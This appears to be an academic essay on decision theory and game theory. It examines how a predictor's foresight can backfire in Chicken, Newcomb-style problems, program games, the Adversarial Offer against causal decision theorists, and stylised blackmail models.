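Brams looked for the paradox in all 78 games in which two players have two options each and strictly rank the four outcomes. This count treats two games as the same if swapping the rows, the columns or the players turns one into the other. Six of the games, including Chicken, have the paradox. In these six, neither player has a dominant option, and the predictor's foresight leads to an outcome that the agent ranks first but the predictor doesn't.

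Brams and Kilgour add that each of the six games has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. Brams's conditions imply that one is the agent's favourite outcome and the other is the predictor's. Ordinary players might end up at either, but an agent who knows that the predictor will foresee the choice can pick which one they reach.

In two more of the 78 games, foresight leaves the agent with its second-best outcome and the predictor with its third-best, although another outcome would be better for both. They can't reach that outcome because if the predictor foresaw the agent making the choice it requires, the predictor would make a different choice to get a result it liked even more.

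Foresight is more useful to a predictor that would want to punish defiance. Many analysts have described the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of Chicken, in which the Soviet Union could withdraw its missiles or keep them and the United States could blockade the island or bomb it. On that reading, the United States preferred tolerating the missiles to risking nuclear war. A Soviet leadership that expected the United States to foresee its decision should therefore have kept the missiles.

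Brams and Kilgour think the Americans would have preferred to bomb if the missiles stayed. If so, American foresight gave the Soviet Union a reason to withdraw, and both sides got their second-best outcome. They cite Robert Kennedy's statement, "If they did not remove those bases, we would remove them." This is weak evidence, because a bluffing government would have had reason to say the same.

### Moves and countermoves

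Brams's remedy is to change the rules so that players can revise their choices. *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* (Brams 2001) applies his theory of moves to the same crisis. Play starts in one cell of the table, and the players take turns switching their own action until one of them, on their turn, decides to stay. Only the final cell counts, and both players think the whole sequence through before they move.

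Suppose both drivers are swerving and the predictor considers driving straight. The agent would then drive straight too, because the predictor would swerve to avoid a crash. The agent would get 4 and the predictor 2, so the predictor keeps swerving and gets 3. The agent can reason the same way, so mutual swerving is stable.

Driving straight from the start no longer guarantees the agent's best outcome either. If the predictor is swerving, it can switch to driving straight too, and the agent then does best to swerve.

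These rules suit a standoff in which either side can still back down, but not a real collision, because the argument assumes that players can pass through the worst outcome unharmed on the way to a better one. They also don't suit a Newcomb predictor, which fills the box only once. Brams himself identified a second paradox of omniscience, affecting six games, that further moves may not resolve.

Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player makes a single choice. He adds that omniscience is not the only divine property that is a liability in these games. Jordan is right that the theory of moves doesn't solve the original game, since it replaces that game with a different one. In Chicken, the predictor gets a payoff of 2 if the agent chooses once and expects the predictor to make its best response.

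### A Newcomb predictor that would rather not look

Kovařík and colleagues describe a "commitment game" in which a player can end up worse off because it can simulate the other, even when simulation is free and voluntary. They present the game only as a table of payoffs, but it has the structure of Newcomb's problem with 1 in the transparent box and 2 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent's payoff is listed first.

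| | Predictor fills the box | Predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes only the opaque box** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent takes both boxes** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |

This predictor wants to be right and prefers being right about two-boxers, perhaps because it has to provide the prize. If the predictor can't see the choice, the agent takes both boxes, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and gets 2. If the predictor can simulate the agent for free, there is another equilibrium, in which it simulates the agent at least half the time and otherwise fills the box. The agent then one-boxes, which raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers the predictor's from 2 to 1.

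The original equilibrium still exists but is less secure. If there is any chance that the agent will one-box by mistake, a predictor that can look for free does better by looking than by leaving the box empty without looking. An agent who expects the predictor to look will then one-box on purpose. Even a small fee for looking protects the original equilibrium, as long as mistakes are so rare that looking isn't worth the fee. If someone paid the predictor to look, the original equilibrium would disappear.

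Brams counted six games in which the predictor ends up with a lower-ranked outcome than the agent. The commitment game isn't one of them, because two-boxing is dominant for the agent. Both players get their second-best outcome in this game, but the predictor would have got its best without foresight. Foresight can therefore hurt a predictor in more games than Brams's count suggests.

### A partnership that depends on a secret

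In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, the power to predict hurts both players. The predictor invites the agent to start a business together. If the agent accepts, the business succeeds, and the agent puts their own share of the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. The predictor can then leave the account alone, which gives each player 100, or try to guess the password and steal the money. A correct guess gives the predictor 200 and the agent −10. A wrong guess sends the predictor to jail, for a payoff of −999, and leaves the agent with 123.

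There are 456,976 possible passwords, and guessing is worthwhile only for someone about 92% sure of the answer, so an ordinary partner leaves the account alone. A predictor that can easily simulate the agent's choice of password would steal the money. The agent therefore turns down the partnership, and both miss out on the 100 they could have had.

The example assumes that simulation also reveals the results of random choices. If the agent could choose the password by rolling dice that the predictor couldn't model, the partnership would survive, because the agent is safe only if the predictor doesn't know the password. Unpredictable randomness had the opposite effect in the trust game, where it kept Alice from learning what she needed to know before trusting the robot.

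### When the agent can foresee the predictor

Gary Drescher first described the "agent simulates predictor" problem, in which the agent has greater foresight than the predictor. The predictor uses a simple procedure, and the agent has enough computing power to run it and find out what is in the opaque box. Whatever the answer, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The predictor can't simulate such a powerful agent, but it can conclude from general reasoning that the agent will two-box. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

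*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents Vladimir Slepnev's formal model of this, in which both players are programs that search for proofs. The agent looks first for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action it finds a proof for. It has unlimited time but only the axioms of ordinary arithmetic. The predictor has limited time but uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which let it prove that the agent's reasoning is sound.

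If the predictor fills the box, the agent can work that out and prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. If the predictor leaves it empty, the agent can prove that two-boxing yields $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. The agent two-boxes in both cases. The predictor can prove this quickly, so it leaves the box empty.

If the two programs swap resources, the agent has too little time to run the predictor, but its stronger axioms let it prove that the predictor will fill the box exactly when the agent one-boxes. It can therefore prove that one-boxing yields $1 million, so it one-boxes and gets a thousand times as much money as it did with more computing power.

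*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game that Slepnev proposed in 2011, which shows the similarity to Chicken. A human and a program that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human writes 9, reasoning that the program will foresee this and respond with 1. The human therefore gets $9, while the program gets only $1 despite being the better predictor.

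If the total can be at most 3 and each player can write only 1 or 2, the payoffs are almost those of Chicken. A commenter on the post points out that a driver who swerves in Chicken prefers the other driver to swerve too, but a player who writes 1 gets $1 whether the other writes 1 or 2.

In all of these games, the player whose choice responds to the other's becomes the follower. In Chicken this is the predictor. In Drescher's problem it is the agent, who knows what is in the box and can only choose the best response to it. Another commenter observes that a rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken, because the rock can't respond to anything.

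### Declining to look, or looking in secret

A predictor could give up its advantage by not looking. In Chicken, this restores the equilibrium in which it drives straight and gets 4, as well as one in which both drivers choose at random. With the ranks as utilities, each driver in the random equilibrium swerves half the time and averages 2.5. That is more than the 2 a driver gets by swerving while the other drives straight, so Kovařík and colleagues are wrong to write that in games like Chicken, both players would prefer either of the other equilibria to the random one. Their claim is true of games in which two people want to meet but disagree about where.

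The agent must also believe that the predictor isn't looking. Against an agent who swerves half the time, looking would raise the predictor's average from 2.5 to 3, so the predictor would be tempted to look in secret. The temptation is greater in the joint project, where learning the password is worth 100. A fee of more than 100 for simulating the agent would remove the temptation and save the partnership.

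The fee for predicting the agent's choice can also be too high. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which a partnership is unfair to the predictor if it never predicts and unfair to the agent if it always does. Either can opt out, so both profit only if the fee is high enough to stop the predictor from always predicting but low enough that it sometimes does.

The predictor could also look and hide its ability to predict. The paradox depends on the agent knowing about that ability, and a secret predictor could average 3 against an agent who swerves half the time. Its record would eventually reveal the ability, because a predictor that always gives its best response never makes the same choice as the agent, while two drivers who each choose at random match about half the time. The probability that two such drivers would go 20 rounds without matching is about one in a million.

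To stay hidden, the predictor would have to make some mistakes on purpose, including crashes. If it copied an ordinary driver perfectly, it would earn no more than an ordinary driver does. Brams (2007) similarly suggests in *Superior Beings* that in certain games a superior player may do well to obscure its choices by acting arbitrarily. Secrecy also has a drawback in trust games, where Bobble is mostly honest only because it knows that Alice can simulate the assistant.

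### Committing to a response

Kovařík and colleagues assume that a player who has simulated the other always plays a best response, so such a player never carries out a threat that isn't credible. They acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely their results apply. A predictor that could bind itself in advance would have more options.

Suppose the predictor in Chicken commits to swerving if it foresees the agent swerving, and to driving straight with probability s if it foresees the agent driving straight. The agent gets 3 from swerving and 4 − 3s on average from driving straight, so if s is above one third, the agent does better to swerve, and both players get 3. The predictor could get 4 instead by committing to drive straight whenever it foresees the agent swerving. Swerving would then give the agent only 2, so s would have to be above two thirds to make swerving the better choice.

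The predictor loses nothing by making either commitment if the agent responds to it. But some agents may be stubborn and drive straight regardless, because they don't know about the commitment, don't believe it, or have made one of their own. Against them, the predictor would get 2 by swerving, but averages only about 1.67 if it keeps the milder commitment and 1.33 if it keeps the greedier one. With the payoffs in the table, either commitment is better than always giving a best response as long as fewer than three quarters of agents are stubborn.

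Commitment therefore involves a general trade-off. A predictor that always responds well to its forecast gets as much as it can from each choice it foresees, but the agent can then determine the predictor's action. Holding a bargaining position lets the predictor influence which choice it foresees, though it must sometimes act against its own interests when the agent doesn't give way. If a crash is very harmful, even a small probability of retaliation is enough to deter a responsive agent, but each crash with a stubborn agent does more damage.

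In a game of chicken, a predictor that looks before it commits may find that the agent is already bound to drive straight, and swerving is then the better response. To avoid this, the predictor would have to commit before looking. But an agent who expects this has a reason to commit even earlier, and if both players bind themselves to driving straight before either learns what the other has done, they crash.

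### Programs that read each other

Mutual transparency might avoid such a race. In a program game, each player submits a computer program to play for them, and each program can read the other's source code. Kovarik and colleagues describe a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one, so the pair is called a program equilibrium.

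Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that the approach works much more generally, by proving a folk theorem for program games. Roughly, this means that players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the payoff the others could hold them down to. In Chicken, for example, both players could submit a program that swerves if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise drives straight. Each would get 3, and a player who alone switched to a different program would get at most 2.

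This method requires the programs to match exactly, so two programs that behave identically but differ in one line of code would defect against each other. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that simulates what the other program does against it and then does the same. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each has a small probability of cooperating without simulating anything. However, the program can't sustain as many cooperative outcomes as a folk theorem allows.

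Recursive joint simulation, the earlier case of simulations nested inside simulations, does allow a folk theorem. Kovarik and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a repeated game in which the first round corresponds to the deepest simulation and later rounds count for less. Only the real agents' actions earn payoffs.

Suppose the device has a 1% chance at each level of not running another simulation. Both agents betray if they have seen a betrayal in a simulation below them, and otherwise cooperate. An agent who has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent who betrays gets 3 if it is real. If it is simulated, its betrayal triggers betrayal at every level above, including the real one, where each player gets 1. Betraying therefore yields an average of 1.02, compared with 2 for cooperating.

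The same reasoning can keep both drivers swerving in Chicken. If one driver goes straight in a simulation, the other can go straight at every later level, where the first driver does best to swerve and gets 2. Going straight then yields an average of 2.02, compared with 3 for swerving.

But transparency does not determine which outcome the players will sustain. Kovarik and colleagues note that an agent could use the same threat to extort an unfair deal, for instance by demanding that the other accept betrayal whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the victim would average about 1.8 and the extorter about 2.1. The victim does better by accepting, because refusing would lead to mutual betrayal and a payoff of 1.

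Transparency also requires each player to know that the code they read is the code they will face. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might supply fake source code or change the program after sharing it. A player in Chicken would have a reason to show a program that always drives straight while running one that can still swerve.

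## Predictors who profit from the agent's losses

In Chicken, the agent can exploit the predictor's foresight because both drivers want to avoid a crash. The agent has no such leverage in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped develop CDT, described a well-known case of this kind, which Solomon (2025) retells in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*. Death has an appointment book that lists the place and time of each person's death. People die if they are at that place at that time, and otherwise survive. Death makes his entries weeks ahead, and the book is never wrong. The agent runs into him in the market at Damascus. Death is surprised, and mentions that they have an appointment tomorrow. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo.

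The story gives Death no payoffs, but he acts like a player who wants to match the agent's choice. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stays in Damascus** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Agent flees to Aleppo** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Under CDT, the agent should go wherever Death is less likely to be. Death's surprise suggests that the book lists Aleppo, so the agent has a reason to stay in Damascus. But as the agent leans towards staying, the book's track record makes Damascus the more likely entry, and fleeing starts to look better. Once the agent settles on either city, the other looks better.

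Solomon favours a version of CDT in which the agent keeps adjusting their probabilities until neither city looks better, which happens when each is 50% likely to be in the book. The agent then rates each choice as an even chance of survival, despite knowing that the book is never wrong. An agent who follows EDT is also indifferent, but because they treat both choices as certain death.

If Death could not predict, each player would do best to pick a city at random, and both would average 0. With perfect foresight, Death gets 1 every time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, being able to simulate the other player never hurts the simulator, whatever the fee. Such a game has a value v, which the predictor can guarantee itself on average without any foresight. It can still do so when simulation is available, so it gets at least v in every equilibrium. The agent loses the predictor's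 net gain plus any simulation fee, so it loses at least v. In Chicken, a predictor's payoff of 3 or 4 depends on the agent swerving, so the predictor can't guarantee either.

In their example, a guessing game, the agent and the predictor each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. The agent pays the predictor 1 if the numbers match, and otherwise the predictor pays the agent 1. A predictor that guesses blindly against a random choice averages −0.8, while one that can simulate the agent for free gets 1.

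### The Frustrater

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells add a safe option, an envelope containing $40, which the agent can take instead of box A or box B. The predictor, called the Frustrater, divides $100 between the boxes. If it expects the agent to take one box, it puts all the money in the other. If it expects the agent to take the envelope, it puts $50 in each box. This rule is a best response for a predictor that has to put $100 in the boxes and keeps whatever the agent leaves there.

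CDT never recommends the envelope. Whatever the agent believes about the prediction, the expected contents of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more. But if the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and divides its errors evenly between the other two options, people who take a box average $7.50.

Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, and they reject the usual comparison with Newcomb's problem. One-boxers usually choose in a room that contains more than $1 million, and two-boxers in a room that contains $1,000, so two-boxers can blame their poor results on their circumstances. They can't do this in a second example, the Semi-Frustrater, because every room contains $105.

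In that example the agent presses a white or a black button, and wins $100 if the predictor expected the other one. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5. But the predictor scans only half of the agent's brain, so it correctly predicts 90% of right-handed presses and only 50% of left-handed ones. Agents who use their right hand average $15, and those who use their left average $50. Yet for either button, using the right hand earns $5 more whatever the predictor expected. Spencer and Wells conclude that following dominance reasoning can be a mistake, and they defend two-boxing on other grounds.

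Solomon replies that the envelope's appeal comes from risk aversion, which CDT can accommodate. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, which gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for instance by squaring it. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. A given box then has a 75% chance of containing at least $50 and a 25% chance of containing $100. The theory values the box at 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25², or $31.25, so the agent takes the envelope. With other probabilities or milder risk aversion, the agent would still take a box.

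Combining two-boxing with taking the envelope is harder than it looks. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer test the combination by doubling the money in the boxes to $200 and letting the agent pay $20 for the envelope instead of taking it for free. A second predictor adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if it expects the agent to pay. With perfect predictors, agents who pay end up with $60 and those who take the envelope for free get $40, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends taking a box. Someone who two-boxes because the money is already in place, and who also avoids frustrated boxes, should presumably take the envelope for free, which no weighted average of EDT and CDT recommends.

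### The Adversarial Offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who makes money by predicting what a buyer will do. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and we assume for now that he cannot randomise in a way she can't predict.

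If the buyer buys a box, it contains $3 only if the predictor was wrong. She therefore expects to gain $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25, and he expects to lose the same amount. EDT recommends buying nothing.

CDT recommends buying a box. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities, before he takes his own choice into account, that the seller predicted he would buy box 1, box 2 or neither, respectively. These add up to 1.

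- Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂.
- Box 2 contains money with probability p₀ + p₁.

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so one of the boxes must have a probability of 1/2 or more of containing money. That box has expected contents of at least $1.50 and costs $1, so CDT values the purchase at $0.50 or more. Once he has paid, the buyer agrees with the seller that the box he chose is worth only $0.75.

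Unlike a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, the buyer can't blame his circumstances. Whenever he buys an empty box, the other one contains $3, and buying that one instead would have made him $2.

The seller also has an incentive to cheat, since after making her prediction she would save money by leaving both boxes empty. A buyer who expected that would buy nothing, because the proof above depends on at least one box being full. She therefore has to commit to the rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a version in which an outside predictor fills the boxes and the seller never looks inside. They use it to answer the objection that she knows more than the buyer, but it would also reassure him that the boxes were filled as promised. If she keeps the promise, she pays out an average of $0.75 per sale and receives $1.

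### How accurate the seller has to be

With $3 in the boxes, the seller profits only if she is right more than two thirds of the time. A less accurate seller can put in less. Suppose her accuracy is 1/2 + e and she puts in $X. CDT still recommends buying if X/2 is greater than 1, so X must be above 2. She profits if (1/2 − e)X is less than 1, so X must be below 2/(1 − 2e). Some value of X meets both conditions whenever e is above zero.

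At 55% accuracy, for example, she could put in $2.10. She would gain an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055 per sale, while the buyer would expect to gain at least $0.05. At any accuracy, she earns most by putting in just over $2.

| Accuracy | Sum must be between | Seller's gain per sale at $2.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.00 and $2.04 | $0.015 |
| 55% | $2.00 and $2.22 | $0.096 |
| 75% | $2.00 and $4.00 | $0.498 |
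| 90% | $2.00 and $10.00 | $0.799 |

A seller who knows nothing about the buyer could be right half the time by filling a box at random, so she only has to do slightly better than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, where players also lose if their opponent can predict them. By October 2020, one online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. Most of those people had little at stake, so they may have been easier to predict than a careful buyer.

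### An incentive to find causal decision theorists

Newcomb's predictor gives every two-boxer $1,000, so it has no financial reason to look for people who follow CDT. They would pay at most $1,000 to play, because they expect the opaque box to be empty. Some philosophers therefore regard Newcomb's problem as too rare to matter in practice, even if CDT gets it wrong. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller in the Adversarial Offer has a reason to make it to CDT agents. Unlike a blackmailer, she doesn't need to threaten anyone, and it makes no difference which decision theory she follows.

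The seller's profit depends on who buys. With a $3 prize and 75% accuracy, she makes on average $0.25 from a predictable buyer but loses $0.50 to one who picks a box by an unpredictable coin toss. If more than a third of her buyers toss coins, she loses money overall. Examining people could also easily cost her more than $0.25 each, though she can multiply all the sums by a thousand to cover this. She therefore has a financial incentive to look for wealthy, predictable people who follow CDT.

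### Paying to avoid the offer

A buyer who accepts the offer might still profit by luck, but Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which he is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer he can pay $0.20 to cancel the offer. He can't commit on Monday to what he will choose on Tuesday.

On Monday, a buyer who follows CDT treats Tuesday's purchase like any other future event. He knows he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose $0.25. Paying $0.20 to prevent the purchase looks better, although he could refuse both offers and lose nothing. The two offers form a Dutch book, a set of deals that someone accepts one at a time and that together guarantee a loss. Using EDT on Monday would not help him if he knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday. The seller would prefer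 him to refuse Monday's offer, since she expects to make $0.25 from the boxes.

CDT agents also change their minds in Newcomb's problem. They would pay to commit to one-boxing before the examination, but they two-box after it. Their defence is that the examination ends their influence over the opaque box. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction before both days.

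Related examples involve no seller. Spencer published one in 2021, which Solomon discusses. The agent can enter one room and get $35, or enter another and face the Frustrater. CDT recommends the $35, although the agent could get $40 by taking the envelope in the other room. In *Frustration and Delay*, CDT recommends turning down a free $1,000 that comes with five more minutes to choose between two boxes, and the agent foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer.

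A CDT agent could avoid paying the $0.20 by following the plan they would have chosen on Monday, since planning to buy nothing is better than planning to pay. This change to CDT doesn't help when the agent's only decision is about the boxes, and it can make the theory's advice depend on irrelevant earlier choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, is examined by the predictor on Friday and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On one reading, the modified theory recommends one-boxing only because Thursday's trivial decision came before the examination.

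### Tossing a coin

If the seller has filled one box, a buyer who chooses by tossing a coin she can't predict has an even chance of finding $3, so he gains $0.50 on average. EDT strictly recommends this over declining. CDT values the coin toss at the average of the two boxes' values, so it never ranks tossing above taking the better box. It permits tossing only if the boxes look equally good, and the buyer could then also break the tie by alphabetical order, which the seller can predict. The seller might also remove the tie by always adding a cent to one box.

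Arif Ahmed made a similar point about Death in Damascus by offering the agent a coin that Death can't predict. Ahmed thinks the agent should obviously toss it, since it gives an even chance of survival. Solomon defends being indifferent to the coin, arguing that it is as likely to raise the agent's chance of dying as to lower it. But he assumes the agent thinks death is only 50% likely after choosing a city, which conflicts with Death's book never being wrong. Given the book's record, choosing a city without the coin means near-certain death, and tossing the coin halves the risk.

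The seller can respond by punishing buyers who randomise. Leaving both boxes empty when she predicts a coin toss may not work, because a buyer who suspects that she expects him to toss a coin will think both boxes are probably empty. If he follows CDT, he will then buy nothing.

The seller does better if she can watch the buyer choose and empty the boxes when he tosses a coin. Tossing the coin then causes the boxes to be empty, so its value under CDT is about −$1. The buyer goes back to choosing without a coin, and the original argument applies again. The seller's threat is credible because emptying the boxes saves her money.

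Neal calls Nozick's rule against randomising an unmotivated restriction, as odd as penalising anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. The seller, however, has a clear motive for such a rule, but it would be hard to enforce. Neal suggests that someone could randomise mentally, by taking one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. A seller who watched for coin tosses would miss this, though one who simulated the buyer's thoughts might predict the result.

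### Must a good causal decision theorist be unpredictable?

Some defenders of CDT might say that anyone the seller can predict is not really following the theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond with the example of a buyer that is a deterministic computer program. However the program reasons, a seller who has its source code can predict its choice perfectly by running it. The defence therefore implies that no such program could follow CDT, a conclusion they find unsatisfactory.

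Neal gives the defence some support. He argues that a related problem, in which the agent can buy insurance against the predictor's forecast, can't be set up without a predictor that simulates thoughts. He also argues that CDT reasoning in that problem can make mental randomisation unavoidable. A buyer in the Adversarial Offer may similarly waver between the boxes, and a seller who knows only the buyer's habits might predict no better than chance. But people who waver may still tend to settle on the same choice.

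Another defence relies on ratifiability. A choice is ratifiable if CDT still recommends it once the agent knows they will choose it. Buying box 1 is not ratifiable, because the buyer would then expect the money to be in box 2, and the reverse is true of buying box 2. Declining isn't ratifiable either, because the seller has probably put $3 in both boxes. If the buyer can randomise unpredictably, the only ratifiable choice is to pick each box half the time, which makes the buyer a profit. But if the seller can predict that the buyer will randomise, and leaves both boxes empty in that case, randomising isn't ratifiable either.

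In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends a similar view. He argues that a choice should have the best expected effects given what the agent believes when making it. No choice in the Adversarial Offer meets this standard, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't predict how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than someone who follows EDT and declines. The buyer should therefore refuse to pay the $0.20 on Monday.

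If the seller can foresee it, there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz doesn't find it appealing to call a purchase the right choice, but he can understand the view that rationality doesn't settle the choice here. He thinks it would then be reasonable for someone who knew they were inclined to buy a box anyway to pay the $0.20. This answers the charge that CDT recommends the loss, but it doesn't protect the buyer from a seller who knows how the buyer usually resolves indecision.

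Schwarz finds a case by Gallow more troubling. The agent takes box A, B or C and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box and a loss of $100 in the remaining one. Suppose the agent has taken A. If they plan to swap, A probably contains the loss and B nothing, so swapping is worth $100. If they plan to keep A, it probably contains nothing and B contains $100, so swapping is again worth $100. CDT therefore always recommends swapping, so the agent usually pays $60 for an empty box. EDT recommends keeping the first box, which usually means breaking even. Schwarz blames the setup, because the predictor fills the first box differently for agents it expects to swap. Whoever collects the $60 would have a reason to set the boxes up this way.

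### More cautious versions of CDT

Solomon's appeal to risk aversion can also be applied to the Adversarial Offer, but it protects the buyer only from less accurate sellers. If he squares probabilities and thinks each box is 50% likely to contain $3, he values a purchase at $3 × 0.5² − $1 = −$0.25 and declines. But a seller who is right 90% of the time could put in $5 instead. He would then value at least one box at $0.25 or more above its price, and she would make an average of $0.50 per sale.

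In *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, Borchert (2023) questions whether agents in such cases should have exact probabilities for what the boxes contain. A long record can show how often the predictor is right given each choice, but not what the predictor forecast this time. Without a definite probability for that forecast, CDT can't calculate expected values, so it doesn't recommend taking one of the Frustrater's boxes.

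Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a rule for such agents. The buyer considers several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. He then buys nothing, so the seller makes no money from him. He still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is better on every set. But once he has decided to decline the seller's offer, her record is evidence that both boxes are probably full, so to stick to his decision he has to keep taking seriously the possibility that either box is empty.

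## Threats made only to those expected to give in

A blackmailer whose target refuses has wasted effort and may be reported to the police. Knowing in advance who will pay removes much of that risk. The seller in the Adversarial Offer also makes money from predictable people, but without threatening anyone.

### What a forecast is worth to a blackmailer

The model below is a simple illustration, not a published result. A blackmailer knows an embarrassing secret about each of many people and can demand $100 from any of them for keeping quiet. Each refusal costs the blackmailer $50, and 30% of them would pay.

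Suppose 30% of people would pay a blackmailer $100 if threatened, and each threat to someone who refuses costs the blackmailer $50. Without forecasts, threatening everyone loses an average of $5 per person (0.3 × $100 − 0.7 × $50 = −$5), so the blackmailer does better to threaten no one. If the blackmailer can forecast responses and is right about 90% of payers and 90% of refusers, then out of 100 people, the blackmailer will expect 27 payers and seven refusers to pay. Threatening only those 34 brings in $2,700 and costs $350, a gain of about $69 per threat.

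Blackmail without forecasts is profitable only if more than a third of people would pay. With forecasts that are 90% accurate, the blackmailer's best response depends on the share of payers:

- Below about 5%, threaten nobody, because more than two thirds of those who look like payers would refuse.
- Between about 5% and 82%, threaten only those who look like payers.
- Above about 82%, threaten everyone, because more than a third of those who look like refusers would pay.

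When nearly everyone pays, the forecast doesn't protect those who refuse, even though it is as accurate as before. The upper limit also depends on how much a refusal costs the blackmailer. If it costs $1 instead of $50, the limit falls from 82% to 8%, so everyone gets a threat even when only 30% of people pay. Forecasts are therefore of little use to someone who sends threats by mass email, since each refusal costs them almost nothing.

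### When a policy of refusing pays

Suppose the blackmailer threatens only those who look like payers, and that anyone who refuses suffers a harm H. Let D be the demand and q the accuracy of the forecast, the same for payers and refusers. Someone whose policy is to refuse gets a threat only when the blackmailer makes a mistake, and loses (1 − q)H on average. Someone whose policy is to pay gets a threat whenever the forecast is right, and loses qD. Refusing is the better policy when:

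(1 − q)H < qD, or q > H/(H + D)

If the harm is equivalent to losing $1,000 and the demand is $100, the threshold is 1,000/1,100, or about 0.909. The blackmailer described earlier is 90% accurate, just under the threshold, so on average refusers lose $100 and payers lose $90.

The threshold gives the blackmailer a reason to limit the demand. If people know how accurate the forecast is and can choose a policy that the blackmailer will detect, they will pay only when the demand is low enough that paying is the better policy.

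| Accuracy of the forecast | Largest demand at which paying is still the better policy (H = $1,000) |
|---|---|
| 50% | $1,000 |
| 75% | $333 |
| 90% | $111 |
| 99% | $10 |
| 99.9% | $1 |

Blackmailing people who decide their response in advance becomes less profitable as forecasts improve, and a perfect forecaster can't gain anything by it. As in Chicken, the predictor is at a disadvantage because the agent knows the predictor will respond to what it foresees. But people who decide only after the threat arrives will pay up to $1,000 however accurate the forecasts are, and a good forecaster can identify them.

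Which policy does better also depends on how many other people pay. Suppose that 30% of people pay at first, and that people gradually adopt whichever policy does better. If the blackmailer's predictions are 90% accurate, paying does slightly better, so it spreads until more than 82% of people pay. The blackmailer then threatens everyone, and refusing becomes much worse than paying. At 95% accuracy, refusers lose $50 on average and payers lose $95, so refusing spreads instead. Once fewer than about 2.6% of people would pay, threats are no longer profitable, and everyone else's refusals protect the few remaining payers. But if more than about 90% of people paid at first, a blackmailer with 95% accuracy would threaten everyone and paying would persist.

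### Would the blackmailer carry out the threat?

These calculations assume that the blackmailer releases the secret of anyone who refuses to pay. But releasing a secret brings the blackmailer no money. If the $50 cost comes from releasing it, for instance because this risks arrest, the blackmailer would rather not release it after a refusal. The threat is then no more credible than the shop owner's threat of a price war. Even a perfect forecast can't make a threat profitable against people who know it won't be carried out.

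In an example from *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, making a threat is slightly costly, and the blackmailer makes it only after predicting that the victim will pay. The threat is easier to believe if the blackmailer has already spent the $50 by the time the victim refuses. If releasing the secret then costs nothing more, a small grudge or a concern for reputation is enough to make the threat credible.

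Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which the victim's credibility matters more. Stormy knows about an indiscretion of Donald's and considers blackmailing him. He could expose her as a blackmailer, but that would make his indiscretion public and both would suffer. Paying is better for him, and Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. She would have no threat left to carry out if Donald exposed her, since his own act would reveal the secret, but she doubts that he would do it.

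Schwarz suggests that Donald could deter blackmail without a new decision theory. If he had enough pride to prefer taking Stormy down with him, CDT would recommend exposing her, and people known to be vengeful rarely receive such threats. But spite also helps blackmailers, because it makes their threats to release a secret more credible.

### Straight and counterfactual predictors

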